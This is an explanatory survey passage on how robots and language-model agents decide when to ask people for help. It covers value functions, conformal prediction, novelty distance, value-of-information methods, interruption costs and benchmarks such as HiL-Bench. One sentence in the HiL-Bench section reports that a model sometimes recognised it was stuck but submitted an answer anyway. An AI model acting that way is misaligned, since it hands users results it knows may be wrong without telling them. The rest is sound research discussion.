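A value function estimates how well the whole task will turn out, so it can give a warning even when the scene is familiar and the next action seems clear. *Asking for Help* (Gokmen, Ho and Khansari, 2023) used one for robots that open latched doors in office buildings. In one failed run, the door was opening normally, but the robot's elbow was about to hit the frame. The value dropped below −0.3, and the robot stopped and asked for help.

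Their network outputs the robot's next movement and the value together. To train the value, the researchers gave each frame of a recorded run the target

γ^Δ × *r*

where *r* is 1 if the run succeeded and −1 if it failed, Δ is how far the frame is from the end of the run, and γ is a number below 1. The target is therefore near zero early in a run and approaches 1 or −1 towards the end. The best version measured Δ by how much the camera image changed, not by time, which probably helped with frames in which the robot stood still.

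The robot asks when the value stays at or below −0.15 for 20 frames (two seconds), so a brief dip doesn't trigger a request. Waiting only half a second made the predictions slightly worse.

On more than 2,000 held-out runs, 86% of the robot's requests came in failed runs (precision), and it asked in 81% of failed runs (recall). A classifier trained only to label frames by the outcome of their run reached 73% precision and 74% recall. But precision depends on how often the robot fails. The reported accuracy of 89% implies about a third of the test runs failed and the robot asked unnecessarily in about 7% of successful runs. With the same error rates, precision would be about 68% for a policy that succeeds 85% of the time, as the paper's did.

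This signal requires many examples of failure. Gokmen and colleagues used about 9,000 robot runs, collected over several months with more than 100 earlier policies and labelled by hand as successes or failures. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses the shortage of failures with a form of nearest-neighbour classification that identifies unsafe states. Closeness signals danger here because the stored examples include states that people have judged unsafe. The researchers used this method to build a warning system for a camera-guided quadcopter.

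### When more than one action remains

Instead of scoring the input, a system can list the actions it might take and ask if it can't narrow them down to one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo that does this for robots whose plans come from a language model. If somebody says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, KnowNo works as follows:

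1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model treats these as a multiple-choice question and assigns a probability to each letter.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a calibrated threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

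The calibration uses scenarios for which a person has marked the correct option. The system scores each scenario as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that option. With 99 scenarios and a target of 85%, it takes the 85th-smallest score. If that score is 0.7, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. The robot would therefore ask a question if the plastic bowl had 0.5 and the metal one 0.4, because both options remain. If the plastic bowl had 0.5 and no other option had more than 0.2, the robot would go ahead, even though a plain confidence rule might treat 0.5 as too low.

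The kept set contains the correct option in at least 85% of new scenarios on average, however poor the model's probabilities are. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and a stricter setting, so the guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. For tasks with several steps, they scored each task by the correct step in which the model was least confident, which lets one threshold cover the whole task.

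In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which it knew. It completed 74% of the tasks, close to the 75% target, compared with 38% when it never asked. It needed help on 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. With a simpler rule, which added options until their combined probability reached a set level, the robot needed help on 72% of steps for a similar success rate. In these tests, the person answers by choosing between actions, which gives the robot a label.

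The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its execution. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot had a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and that the person answers faithfully.

The language models in these tests are now old, but swapping them still shows how poor probabilities affect how often the system asks. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the system asked in 86% of scenarios instead of 67%, but it still reached its planning target.

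The guarantee holds only when new scenarios come from the same source as the calibration set, so it does not cover novel situations. If the kitchen gets an appliance that was in none of the calibration scenarios, the model could give a wrong action a probability of 0.95. That would leave only one option, so the robot would not ask.

### Facts that only the user has

Using distance as the signal has two further problems when an agent is built on a large language model. The model's training data are usually unavailable, so a designer can't use them as the reference set. Also, many requests the agent should ask about are ordinary except for a missing fact, like the request for directions to New York.

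*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents notice such gaps. Each of its 150 software-engineering tasks and 150 database tasks has three to five hidden "blockers". A blocker is a gap that prevents a correct solution and that the agent can't fill by searching or guessing. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. One database task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of how quick they must be.

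Most blockers become apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11% of the blockers when it could only read the description of a database task, and 61% when it could also explore the database. A novelty score computed from the initial request would be unlikely to reveal the blockers that appear later. A score recomputed as the agent works would have more information, but it would still have to detect that something is missing, and distance is a poor measure of that.

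The agents can question a simulated person, played by a language model that has a list of the blockers. If a question targets a blocker, the model supplies the missing information. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question". The answers are facts and clarifications, so the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can obtain or use explanations.

Its main score, Ask-F1, combines precision, here the share of questions that target a blocker, with recall, the share of blockers that the agent asks about:

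Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to uncover four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. If it uncovered the same four blockers with five questions, its Ask-F1 would be 80%.

When given all the missing information in advance, the four models in the main comparison solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 67–85% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. The next table gives results, as percentages, for six models that had to ask for the information.

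| Model | Database tasks solved | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Software tasks solved | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 61 | 54 | 57 | 9 | 35 | 26 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39 | 63 | 43 | 51 | 15 | 35 | 27 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 | 59 | 36 | 44 | 5 | 36 | 48 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 23 | 54 | 32 | 1 | 27 | 52 | 36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 52 | 69 | 59 | 32 | 55 | 43 | 48 |
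| Kimi-k2.6 | 29 | 43 | 65 | 52 | 0 | 14 | 55 | 22 |

The drop is large partly because the agent has to resolve every blocker. If an agent independently had a 61% chance of asking about each of four blockers, it would ask about all four on 14% of attempts, and on at least one of three attempts 36% of the time. That is close to Claude Opus 4.6's result on the database tasks. The simulated person is also stricter than most colleagues, since it rejects broad questions and resolves at most one blocker per question.

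Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failed runs by type. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex mostly acted on wrong beliefs without detecting a gap. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" even though, according to the documentation, it didn't exist in the live database. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, much like the models in *Knowing but Not Showing*. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked many broad questions about databases, averaging 6.6 per task. A better detector might help with the GPT models' failures, but in those Claude runs the model had already detected the problem.

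Trinh and colleagues improved this behaviour by fine-tuning Qwen3 32B, an open model. They gave it a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a new blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, the model also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. In a task with four blockers, asking a question therefore raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of uncovering a new one. Training improved precision, recall and the number of tasks solved. Training only on database tasks also improved the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Each test set had only 30 tasks, so a single task changes the success rate by more than three percentage points.

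### What distance still offers

The other signals need information that may not exist when a system is new. The value function needed thousands of labelled runs, and KnowNo needs scenarios with the correct action marked. Preparing 400 of these scenarios took the researchers 1.5 to 4 hours. Distance needs only stored inputs. It can also reveal an error when the model is confident, as it does at the centre of the ring, because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence in its output.

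In *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025), a robot completes a whole run before asking an expert for help, so the expert doesn't have to take over in real time. The robot then asks for the correct action in states whose distance to the *K*-th nearest expert-labelled state exceeds a threshold. On simulated robotics tasks, the method matched or exceeded the expert's performance and made up to 96% fewer requests than a comparison method.

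Firouzkouhi and colleagues set the threshold at a quantile of the scores from the learner's own runs. Those runs include novel states, so a 5% level sets the expected request rate, not the false-alarm rate, at roughly 5%. This helps an expert with limited time, but it doesn't determine how many requests prevent an error. The robot asks only after a run, so the answers improve its later behaviour but can't correct that run.

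For a language-model agent, the reference set could be the requests that people have already dealt with. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes a related rule for classifying queries. For each label, the classifier finds the smallest convex region that contains the queries an expert has given that label. It gives a new query the label of the nearest region if the distance to that region is at most τ times the distance to every other region, and otherwise asks the expert for a label.

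With τ = 0.5, the system answers when a request's distances from two regions are 0.1 and 0.4, and asks for an explanation when they are 0.3 and 0.4. But it also answers when they are 10 and 40, because only the ratio matters. The rule therefore detects ambiguity between labels better than it detects novelty. With τ = 0, the system would ask about anything outside the regions, but a convex region drawn around a ring includes the empty centre, so it wouldn't ask about a request there. To make the system ask about unfamiliar requests, a designer would have to limit the distance itself. HiL-Bench doesn't show whether such a limit helps an agent, because none of the agents tested had one.

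### Asking when either signal is high

Distance, confidence and value fail on different inputs, so a designer can combine them. ThriftyDAgger tests this more clearly than Confidence-Based Autonomy does, though it uses ensemble disagreement instead of distance.

ThriftyDAgger also estimates risk, defined as 1 minus the predicted chance of completing the task, with later success counting for less. The robot asks if either disagreement or risk exceeds its own threshold. Each threshold is set so that about 1% of the states the robot has visited lie above it. Hoque and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated arm that has to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder, and repeated the test with each signal removed:

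| What triggers a request | Success without help after training | Human actions per training episode | Success with help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only | 49 of 100 | 7.8 | 18 of 20 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 35.1 | 12 of 20 |
| Either one | 73 of 100 | 43.6 | 20 of 20 |
| The person decides when to step in | 57 of 100 | 20.3 | 20 of 20 |

The combined rule produced a much better policy than either signal alone, but it also collected more human actions, so better timing may not explain the whole gain. Quantity alone doesn't explain it either, since a robot trained on a roughly comparable number of extra demonstrations, without choosing when to ask for them, succeeded in only 24 of 100 trials. When help was available, disagreement alone had only two fewer successes in 20 trials than the combined rule, a difference that could easily be chance.

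The order of the tests also matters. Hoque and colleagues rely on the risk estimate only in states that aren't novel, because a network trained on familiar states may give a meaningless estimate in novel ones. Confidence scores and KnowNo's probabilities may be meaningless on unfamiliar inputs for the same reason. A system can therefore run a distance test first, send very unfamiliar inputs straight to a person, and use the other signal to find errors among the rest.

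Each extra trigger adds requests. In the ring task, disagreement triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, so the total was nearly twice the 1% budget set for each. Two independent tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate have a combined rate of 9.75%. To keep the total at 5%, the designer could set each test to about 2.5%, but each would then catch fewer errors. Requiring both signals to be high would reduce requests much further, but the robot would then jam the ring in a familiar position without asking, however high its estimated risk.

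## Weighing a request against the cost of interrupting

At two minutes each, the 585 daily requests in the base-rate example would take a person more than 19 hours. Whether a request is worth making depends on the loss it prevents and the time it takes.

Let *p* be the chance that the system makes an error at this novelty score if it acts alone. Let *r* be the chance that an answer prevents the error, *L* the loss if the error happens, and *c* the interruption cost, in the same unit as *L*. Acting alone has an expected loss of *pL*. Asking costs *c* and leaves an expected loss of *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Asking is therefore cheaper when

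*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a request takes 2 minutes of somebody's time and an answer prevents 90% of errors. If an error takes an hour to fix, the system should ask when *p*, the probability of an error if it doesn't ask, exceeds 2 / (0.9 × 60), or about 4%. If an error takes five minutes, the threshold rises to about 44%.

The rule is less useful when an error would do irreparable harm. If a designer puts the loss at 10,000 minutes, about a week, the limit on *p* falls to 0.02%, or one error in 4,500. There are too few novel inputs to measure a rate that low. It is safer to require approval for such actions every time.

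### From error rates to a distance threshold

To turn this limit into a distance, a designer needs to know how the error rate changes with distance. The designer can measure this by running the system on inputs whose correct outputs are known, grouping them by distance from the reference set, and counting the errors in each group. The next table shows such groups with invented error rates. Its last two columns give *p* × *r* × *L* in minutes, to compare with the 2 minutes lost to an interruption.

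| Distance | Error rate | One-hour error | Five-minute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1–2 | 3% | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 2–3 | 8% | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| 3–4 | 20% | 10.8 | 0.9 |
| 4–5 | 50% | 27 | 2.3 |

The threshold should be 2 when an error wastes an hour and 4 when it wastes five minutes. One system can use both, with the lower threshold for its riskier actions.

How the error rate changes with distance matters more than the exact figures. If the rate were 10% at every distance, distance would be irrelevant, and the system should always ask when an error wastes an hour and never when it wastes five minutes. If the rate fell with distance, a threshold would make the system ask about the wrong inputs.

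Data are scarcest where the system most needs them. If a designer has only ten inputs beyond a distance of 4 and the system gets five of them wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. That whole range is far above 4%, so the system should ask when a mistake would be a one-hour error, but the range is too wide to decide whether it should ask about five-minute errors. Before each request, the system can record what it would have done, then compare that with the answer to improve the curve. Below the threshold, where it doesn't ask, it has to rely on random checks.

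### Answers that help again

The rule so far counts only the benefit to the current input. Suppose an explanation costs *c*ₑ and also covers *n* later inputs with the same *p*, *r* and *L*. Without the explanation, the system would handle each of those inputs in the cheaper way, either by acting alone or by asking for a label. The explanation therefore saves the smaller of *prL* and *c* each time, and it is worth requesting when

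*prL* + *n* × min(*prL*, *c*) > *c*ₑ

If an explanation takes six minutes and covers nine later inputs, the limit on *p* falls from 44% to 13% for five-minute errors and from 3.7% to 1.1% for one-hour errors. On the distance curve above, the threshold for five-minute errors moves from 4 to 3. If the input never recurs, *n* is 0 and the extra four minutes spent on an explanation gain nothing, so the system should ask for at most a label.

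Predicting whether an input will recur can help a system avoid pointless questions. The robot in *Novelty detection for interactive pose recognition by a social robot* (2015) learned pointing poses by asking people for labels. Before each question, it checked whether the pose was novel, then estimated whether it was likely to happen again. A "curiosity" setting controlled how readily it asked. In three experiments, the system detected up to 84%, 79% and 78% of the novel poses. These figures don't measure how many pointless questions the recurrence estimate prevented.

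A strict version of this filter would suppress questions about rare events that matter. A gas leak may happen only once in a robot's service life, but *prL* is high enough to justify a question even when *n* is 0. The estimate of recurrence should add to the value of asking, and a low estimate should not rule out a question.

### Doing nothing is also an option

Choosing thresholds from costs and benefits long predates language-model agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this approach to LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability *g* that they wanted to use their calendar. LookOut could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

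Each option has one utility if the user wants the service and another if not. These utilities are invented:

| | User wants it | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |

The expected utility of asking is 0.8*g* + 0.7(1 − *g*), and the expected utilities of doing nothing and opening the calendar are calculated the same way. Doing nothing is best when *g* is below 37.5%, opening the calendar is best above 78%, and asking is best in between.

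Now suppose the user is busy with something else, so a question is worth only 0.6 if they want the service and 0.4 if they don't. Asking is then never the best option. The program should do nothing when *g* is below 59% and open the calendar when it is above that. Where it would previously have asked, it now either does nothing or opens the calendar without asking, depending on the message.

Besides acting on a novel input or asking about it, a system usually has a third option, such as putting down what it is carrying or leaving a file unchanged. Asking has to be better than both alternatives. If leaving the file unchanged takes one minute of the user's time, a two-minute question about it is a waste, however novel the file is.

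LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. It could also do less when it was unsure. For example, if it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and let the user choose. Horvitz described the design and the reasoning behind it but did not compare users' results with and without the thresholds.

### Estimating what an answer is worth

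The simple rule needs a value for *r*, which depends on the question. Value-of-information methods estimate the benefit of each possible question by simulating its answers:

VoI(*q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) × *V*(after answer *y*) − *V*(now)

*V* is the expected utility of the best available action, *P*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y*, and the sum covers every possible answer. Suppose a patient has one of two illnesses, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and a correct diagnosis is worth 10. Guessing the more likely illness has an expected value of 6. A question that reveals the illness raises this to 10, so asking is worth 4, the same as *p* × *r* × *L* with a 40% chance of error. In a guessing game with the same probabilities, where a correct answer is worth only 1, asking would be worth 0.4. If the cost of interrupting is 0.5, the system should ask about the illness but guess in the game, whereas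 a confidence threshold would treat the two cases alike.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models do these calculations:

1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want or need.
2. For each yes-or-no or multiple-choice question, it predicts the answers and re-estimates the probabilities as if the user had given each one.
3. It asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most. If no question is worth its cost, it acts.

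The researchers tested the new method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded, on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, recommending flights and shopping online from vague requests. They mainly compared it with a confidence threshold, which they tuned separately for each task and cost of interrupting. By their count, the new method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The next table gives average utility for Gemini on the combined animal and illness tasks.

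| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 (never asking) | −0.96 |

When the penalty for interrupting was highest, the method did worse than never asking. The method asks only when it expects a net gain, so this shouldn't happen on average if the estimates are right. It probably overestimated how much its questions would help, perhaps partly because the models' probabilities were less reliable for illnesses than for animals.

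Dong and colleagues' method requires someone to put the value of a correct diagnosis and the annoyance of a question on one scale, though they call it parameter-free because nobody has to tune a threshold. They also assume the tenth question is as annoying as the first, which is unlikely to match how people feel.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) added the possibility that the user corrects the system after it acts. Its method, REVOIR, compares the value of asking first with the value of acting and perhaps receiving a correction. In the simple rule, a quick correction lowers *L*. If an assistant drafts an email in the wrong tone and the user can fix it in a minute, *prL* is at most 0.9, so a two-minute question is never worthwhile. If the assistant sends the email, *L* may be much higher.

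REVOIR keeps a short, weighted list of guesses about what the user means and simulates the user's replies to several possible questions. It penalizes messages only beyond a set number of words. On ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, two methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty nearly matched REVOIR's accuracy when the first answer was final, but they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a comparison using a smaller model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could correct it. Asking models to reason for longer did not have this effect, as it generally made them ask fewer questions whether or not a question would have helped.

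The other test was planning meals for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask them, which satisfied 44%. Those results depended on examples of other users' preferences. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as a system that always asked, with an eleventh of the questions. Because the researchers set the penalty for asking a question close to zero, this test is better evidence of how well REVOIR chooses questions than of how well it weighs them against annoyance. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, and both papers used simulated users.

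Both methods can also fail on novel inputs because they account only for the possibilities on a list. Suppose a kitchen robot finds an unfamiliar metal cylinder, and its model classifies it as either a flask or a cocktail shaker. Both go in the dishwasher, so the methods assign no value to asking which it is. But if the cylinder is an electric grinder, the dishwasher will ruin it. Running a distance test first could prevent this.

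### How people react to frequent questions

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) compared a robot that asked a question on every turn with one that asked only under certain conditions and one that asked only when the teacher invited it to. They found that constant questions made the interaction undesirable, and proposed letting the teacher decide when the robot asks. This gives the teacher control, but it works poorly for novelty, because a teacher who is looking elsewhere doesn't know that the robot has met something it can't recognise.

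In an earlier pilot by the same group, reported in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz had a robot called Simon use gestures to ask about a demonstration. The questions seemed likely to make teaching more accurate and efficient, but Chao and colleagues also saw signs that teachers disliked the balance of the interaction.

Questions that are best for the learner can be hard for the teacher. *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* argues that such questions slow people down and cause mistakes, which makes the training data worse. In its user study, 26 people taught a NAO robot that chose questions in one of three ways: by its own uncertainty, by how easily one question followed another, or by a mixture of the two. The mixture was a good compromise. A badly ordered series of questions can therefore both raise *c* and lower *r*.

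A robot that asks for less feedback does not necessarily perform worse. In *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019), people completed 77.5% more work with a new version of a feedback-based learning method than with the original. The robot received 48.5% less feedback and performed no worse.

People may also habituate to requests, much as Marsland and colleagues' sonar robot habituated to a corridor wall. Somebody who has approved dozens of harmless actions may start approving without reading, which prevents no errors. If *r* fell from 0.9 to 0.3, the limit on *p* for one-hour errors would rise from about 4% to 11%. Most of the remaining requests would no longer be worth making, and the useful ones would be less effective. A designer can look for signs of this in the system's records, such as replies sent faster than anyone could read the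 request.

### Limiting the number of requests

Telling an agent how busy its user is can change how often it asks questions. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from tasks that agents could normally complete and let the agents ask a simulated user for it. One test added a note about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions. Without asking questions, the agent passed 39.3% of the tasks' checkpoints on average. The last column shows how many percentage points asking added.

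| What the instructions say about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Waiting beside the agent to answer, so it shouldn't guess | 266 | 25.6 |
| Busy with other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Very busy, so interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

The returns diminish quickly. Going from 124 questions to 186 added 6.6 points, while 80 more added only 2.3. The notes vary not only the user's availability but also when they tell the agent to guess, so the result shows that instructions can move an agent along this curve, but not that the agent worked out the value of the user's time. The result comes from one model and a simulated user who never lost patience.

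Per-user settings, like those in LookOut, let people choose the threshold themselves. The risk is that the person who sets it may not be the one harmed by an error. A driver who finds questions irritating can reasonably decide how much weight to give an interruption, but not how much to give a pedestrian's injury. Users should be able to adjust the interruption cost *c*, while the designer keeps control of the error loss *L* for actions that affect other people.

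A daily cap is simple to explain, but the system uses it up on whatever comes first. With a cap of ten, a robot that starts its day in an unfamiliar building may use up its questions by mid-morning and have none left for a dangerous object in the afternoon. The designer can instead add an extra amount to *c* that grows as the system asks questions faster than planned. Adding 3 minutes raises the limit on *p* for one-hour errors from about 4% to 9%, but the system can still ask about any possible error that is serious enough.

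A minimum gap between requests prevents bursts of questions. Novel inputs often arrive together because they share a cause. For example, a new room makes every camera frame unfamiliar, and one question about the room is enough. But if a person is lying on the floor there, a ten-minute gap after that question would suppress a more important one about the person. It is safer to group similar inputs and apply the gap only within each group.

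Batching requests saves the time a person spends switching attention. If switching takes up 1.5 minutes of a two-minute request, five separate requests take 10 minutes and a batch of five takes 4. The batch should list the questions separately. Pu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in agents' questions, and the most common fault was poor quality, mainly because agents had combined several questions into one.

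The system can also defer a request until the person reaches a break. Horvitz recorded how long people read a message before they turned to their calendars. The time rose with message length and then levelled off, so LookOut used the length to decide how long to wait before offering help. A short delay does little harm when the answer concerns a meeting next week, but batching and deferral both do more harm when the system has to keep working without the answer.

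### When an answer comes too late

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer changes during a task. They took 84 tasks with missing information and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model normally took with full instructions. Because they chose the timing, the results don't depend on whether the agent knew to ask. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A missing goal means the agent doesn't know what to produce, and a missing input means it doesn't know which file or data source to use.

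| Missing information | Known from the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, short tool-use tasks | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

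On the short tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through recovered 95% of the success lost through not knowing it. Learning it at 30% recovered a quarter, and at 50% a tenth. Using these shares as *r*, with a loss of one hour, raises the limit on *p* from 3.5% to 13% and then to 33%. A question that was worth asking at the start may therefore not be worth asking twenty minutes later, even if the agent still doesn't know the answer.

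Gulati and colleagues conclude that putting off a question past the middle of a task is worse than never asking, but their figures for code repair don't support this. Learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code. Some of these tasks normally took only one action, so all five points at which the agent could receive the missing information fell on that action, and the test couldn't show any effect of delay. On the short tasks, learning the goal late made no difference. The clearest harm was to tasks with a missing input, where success fell from 0.33 to 0.25, a difference of about two cases in 28. In a third set of tasks, which simulated office work, agents failed so often that timing had little visible effect.

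Agents timed their own questions poorly. In 300 further sessions of office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, on average about halfway through the task, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are no longer the latest. A system with a novelty threshold could address this by scoring the request before its first action and asking at once if the goal is unfamiliar. If only a file is unfamiliar, the system can look around before asking, since it may find the answer itself.

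### Several agents and one person

One person may now supervise several agents, each with its own questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites usage evidence from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, whose users run several agents at once and step in when one needs clarification. It also cites an internal Anthropic study in which employees managed competing requests from agents and built tools to sort them.

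In this model, each agent lacks one piece of information. It can search existing records for it, ask the person, or do other work that doesn't depend on it. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. The model has separate penalties for notifying the person, for having them answer, and for each period of delay. The separation matters because an agent can keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The person then loses only the time it took to notice the notification.

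In one example, the records have a 60% chance of containing the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The penalties are 0.1 for a search, 1 for an answer and 1 for each period of delay, and the person is available half the time. An agent with no other work should ask immediately if the penalty for a notification is 1.5 or less. It should search once before asking if that penalty is 3, three times if it is 8, and six times if it is 60.

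An agent that has other work can do better by asking sooner, because it can work while it waits for the answer, whereas a search would displace that work. An agent with nothing else to do loses little by searching first. With one set of penalties, the chance that the person had to answer rose from 50% to 75% when the agent had one unit of other work, and this policy had the lower total penalty. A low request rate therefore doesn't prove that an asking policy is good.

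The loss from asking a question also depends on which other agents are waiting for the same person. Suppose task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, task B's answer probably isn't, and task C's can come only from the person. Wang and colleagues show that with A and B alone, the person should answer A first. When C joins them, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches the records, because A will probably not need the person. No score calculated from each task separately can give both orders. For two agents that can do nothing until they get an answer, the extra loss from sharing the person is the less urgent task's loss per period of delay, multiplied by the average number of periods before the person is next available. If that task loses 1 per period and the person is available half the time, the extra loss is 2.

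Wang and colleagues built a policy that calculates these costs for every pair of tasks. On 864 artificial cases, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three standard rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a trial with language-model agents doing procurement tasks. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct and that the designer knows how likely each search is to succeed. It accounts for the queue for human attention but not for the risk of acting without an answer, because its agents may not proceed on a guess.

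### When nobody answers

How a system should respond to silence depends on why it asked. LookOut offered an optional service, so it waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when the user seemed more likely to want help, or when it heard a sound like "hmmm". The user could still click its icon later. A system that asked because it might cause damage can't drop the question and go ahead, because silence doesn't reduce *p*.

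The system can use the same estimates to decide how long to wait. With a 10% chance of a one-hour error, an answer is worth 5.4 minutes. If each minute of delay counts as a loss of 0.1 minutes, waiting is worthwhile as long as the system expects a reply within 54 minutes. The system should update that expectation as time passes. If most people reply within five minutes or not at all, a reply is unlikely after half an hour of silence. While it waits, the system can do work that doesn't depend on the answer, as in Wang and colleagues' model. It can also keep one request open instead of sending a new one for every similar input.

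When waiting is no longer worthwhile, the system must choose between acting on its best guess and a safe fallback, such as handing back the task unfinished with a note. Acting has an expected loss of *pL*, which is 6 minutes here, so the system should act if the fallback would lose the user 20 minutes. If an error would lose the user 1,000 minutes, the expected loss rises to 100 minutes and the system should use the fallback. A reversible step, such as saving a draft instead of sending it, is often better than either. None of this applies to requests for permission, where the system must treat silence as a refusal.

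The system must also avoid treating an unanswered input as familiar. If it stored the input without an answer, or with its own guess, the next similar input would fall below the threshold and the system would act on it without asking.

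## What to ask for and how to use the explanation

The kitchen robot could ask a person about the unfamiliar metal cylinder, which is an electric grinder, before loading the dishwasher. What the robot learns depends on the kind of answer it gets.

Suppose an AI system's feature space records only appearance and its novelty threshold is 0.5. Next week it will encounter a steel flask, which is at a distance of 0.2 from the grinder and safe to wash, and a hand blender, which is at a distance of 0.9 and not safe to wash.

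| Answer | What changes in the system | Flask | Hand blender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: "That doesn't go in the dishwasher." | It stores the grinder's vector with that output. | Wrongly kept out | Asks again |
| Demonstration: the person wipes the grinder and puts it on a shelf. | It stores the vector with those actions. | Wrongly wiped and shelved | Asks again |
| Relevant feature: "Check whether it has a motor." | It adds a motor feature and gives appearance less weight. | No longer matched with the grinder | Matched with the grinder |
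| Rule with its reason: "Keep anything with a motor out of water, because water ruins the motor." | It saves a condition, an action and a reason. | Outside the rule | Kept out |

The feature alone doesn't determine an action, so the robot also needs a label for the grinder. The reason can extend the rule to kitchen scales, because water ruins them too even though they have no motor, or limit it by making an exception for waterproof motors. A system can use the reason this way only if it can draw these inferences, as a language model might.

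Suppose the robot handles the grinder 20 more times in a month, and five other motorised appliances 10 times each. The label covers 20 of these later inputs and the rule covers all 70. But if the appliances look different from each other, the rule saves only five requests, because each of the other appliances would have needed just one label. A designer estimating the future value of an answer should therefore count the new kinds of input it covers, not every repetition.

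### Which questions people prefer

In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) compared three kinds of question. In a label query, the robot performs a movement and asks whether it was right. In a demonstration query, it sets up a starting position and asks the person to continue. In a feature query, it asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether the angle of a bottle matters.

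In a first study of what people ask when they are the learners, twelve participants watched two recorded demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as stacking coloured circles like a sandwich. They could ask any questions before and while doing the task themselves. They asked about 41 questions each, of which 82% were feature queries, 14% label queries and 4% demonstration queries. Most were yes-or-no questions.

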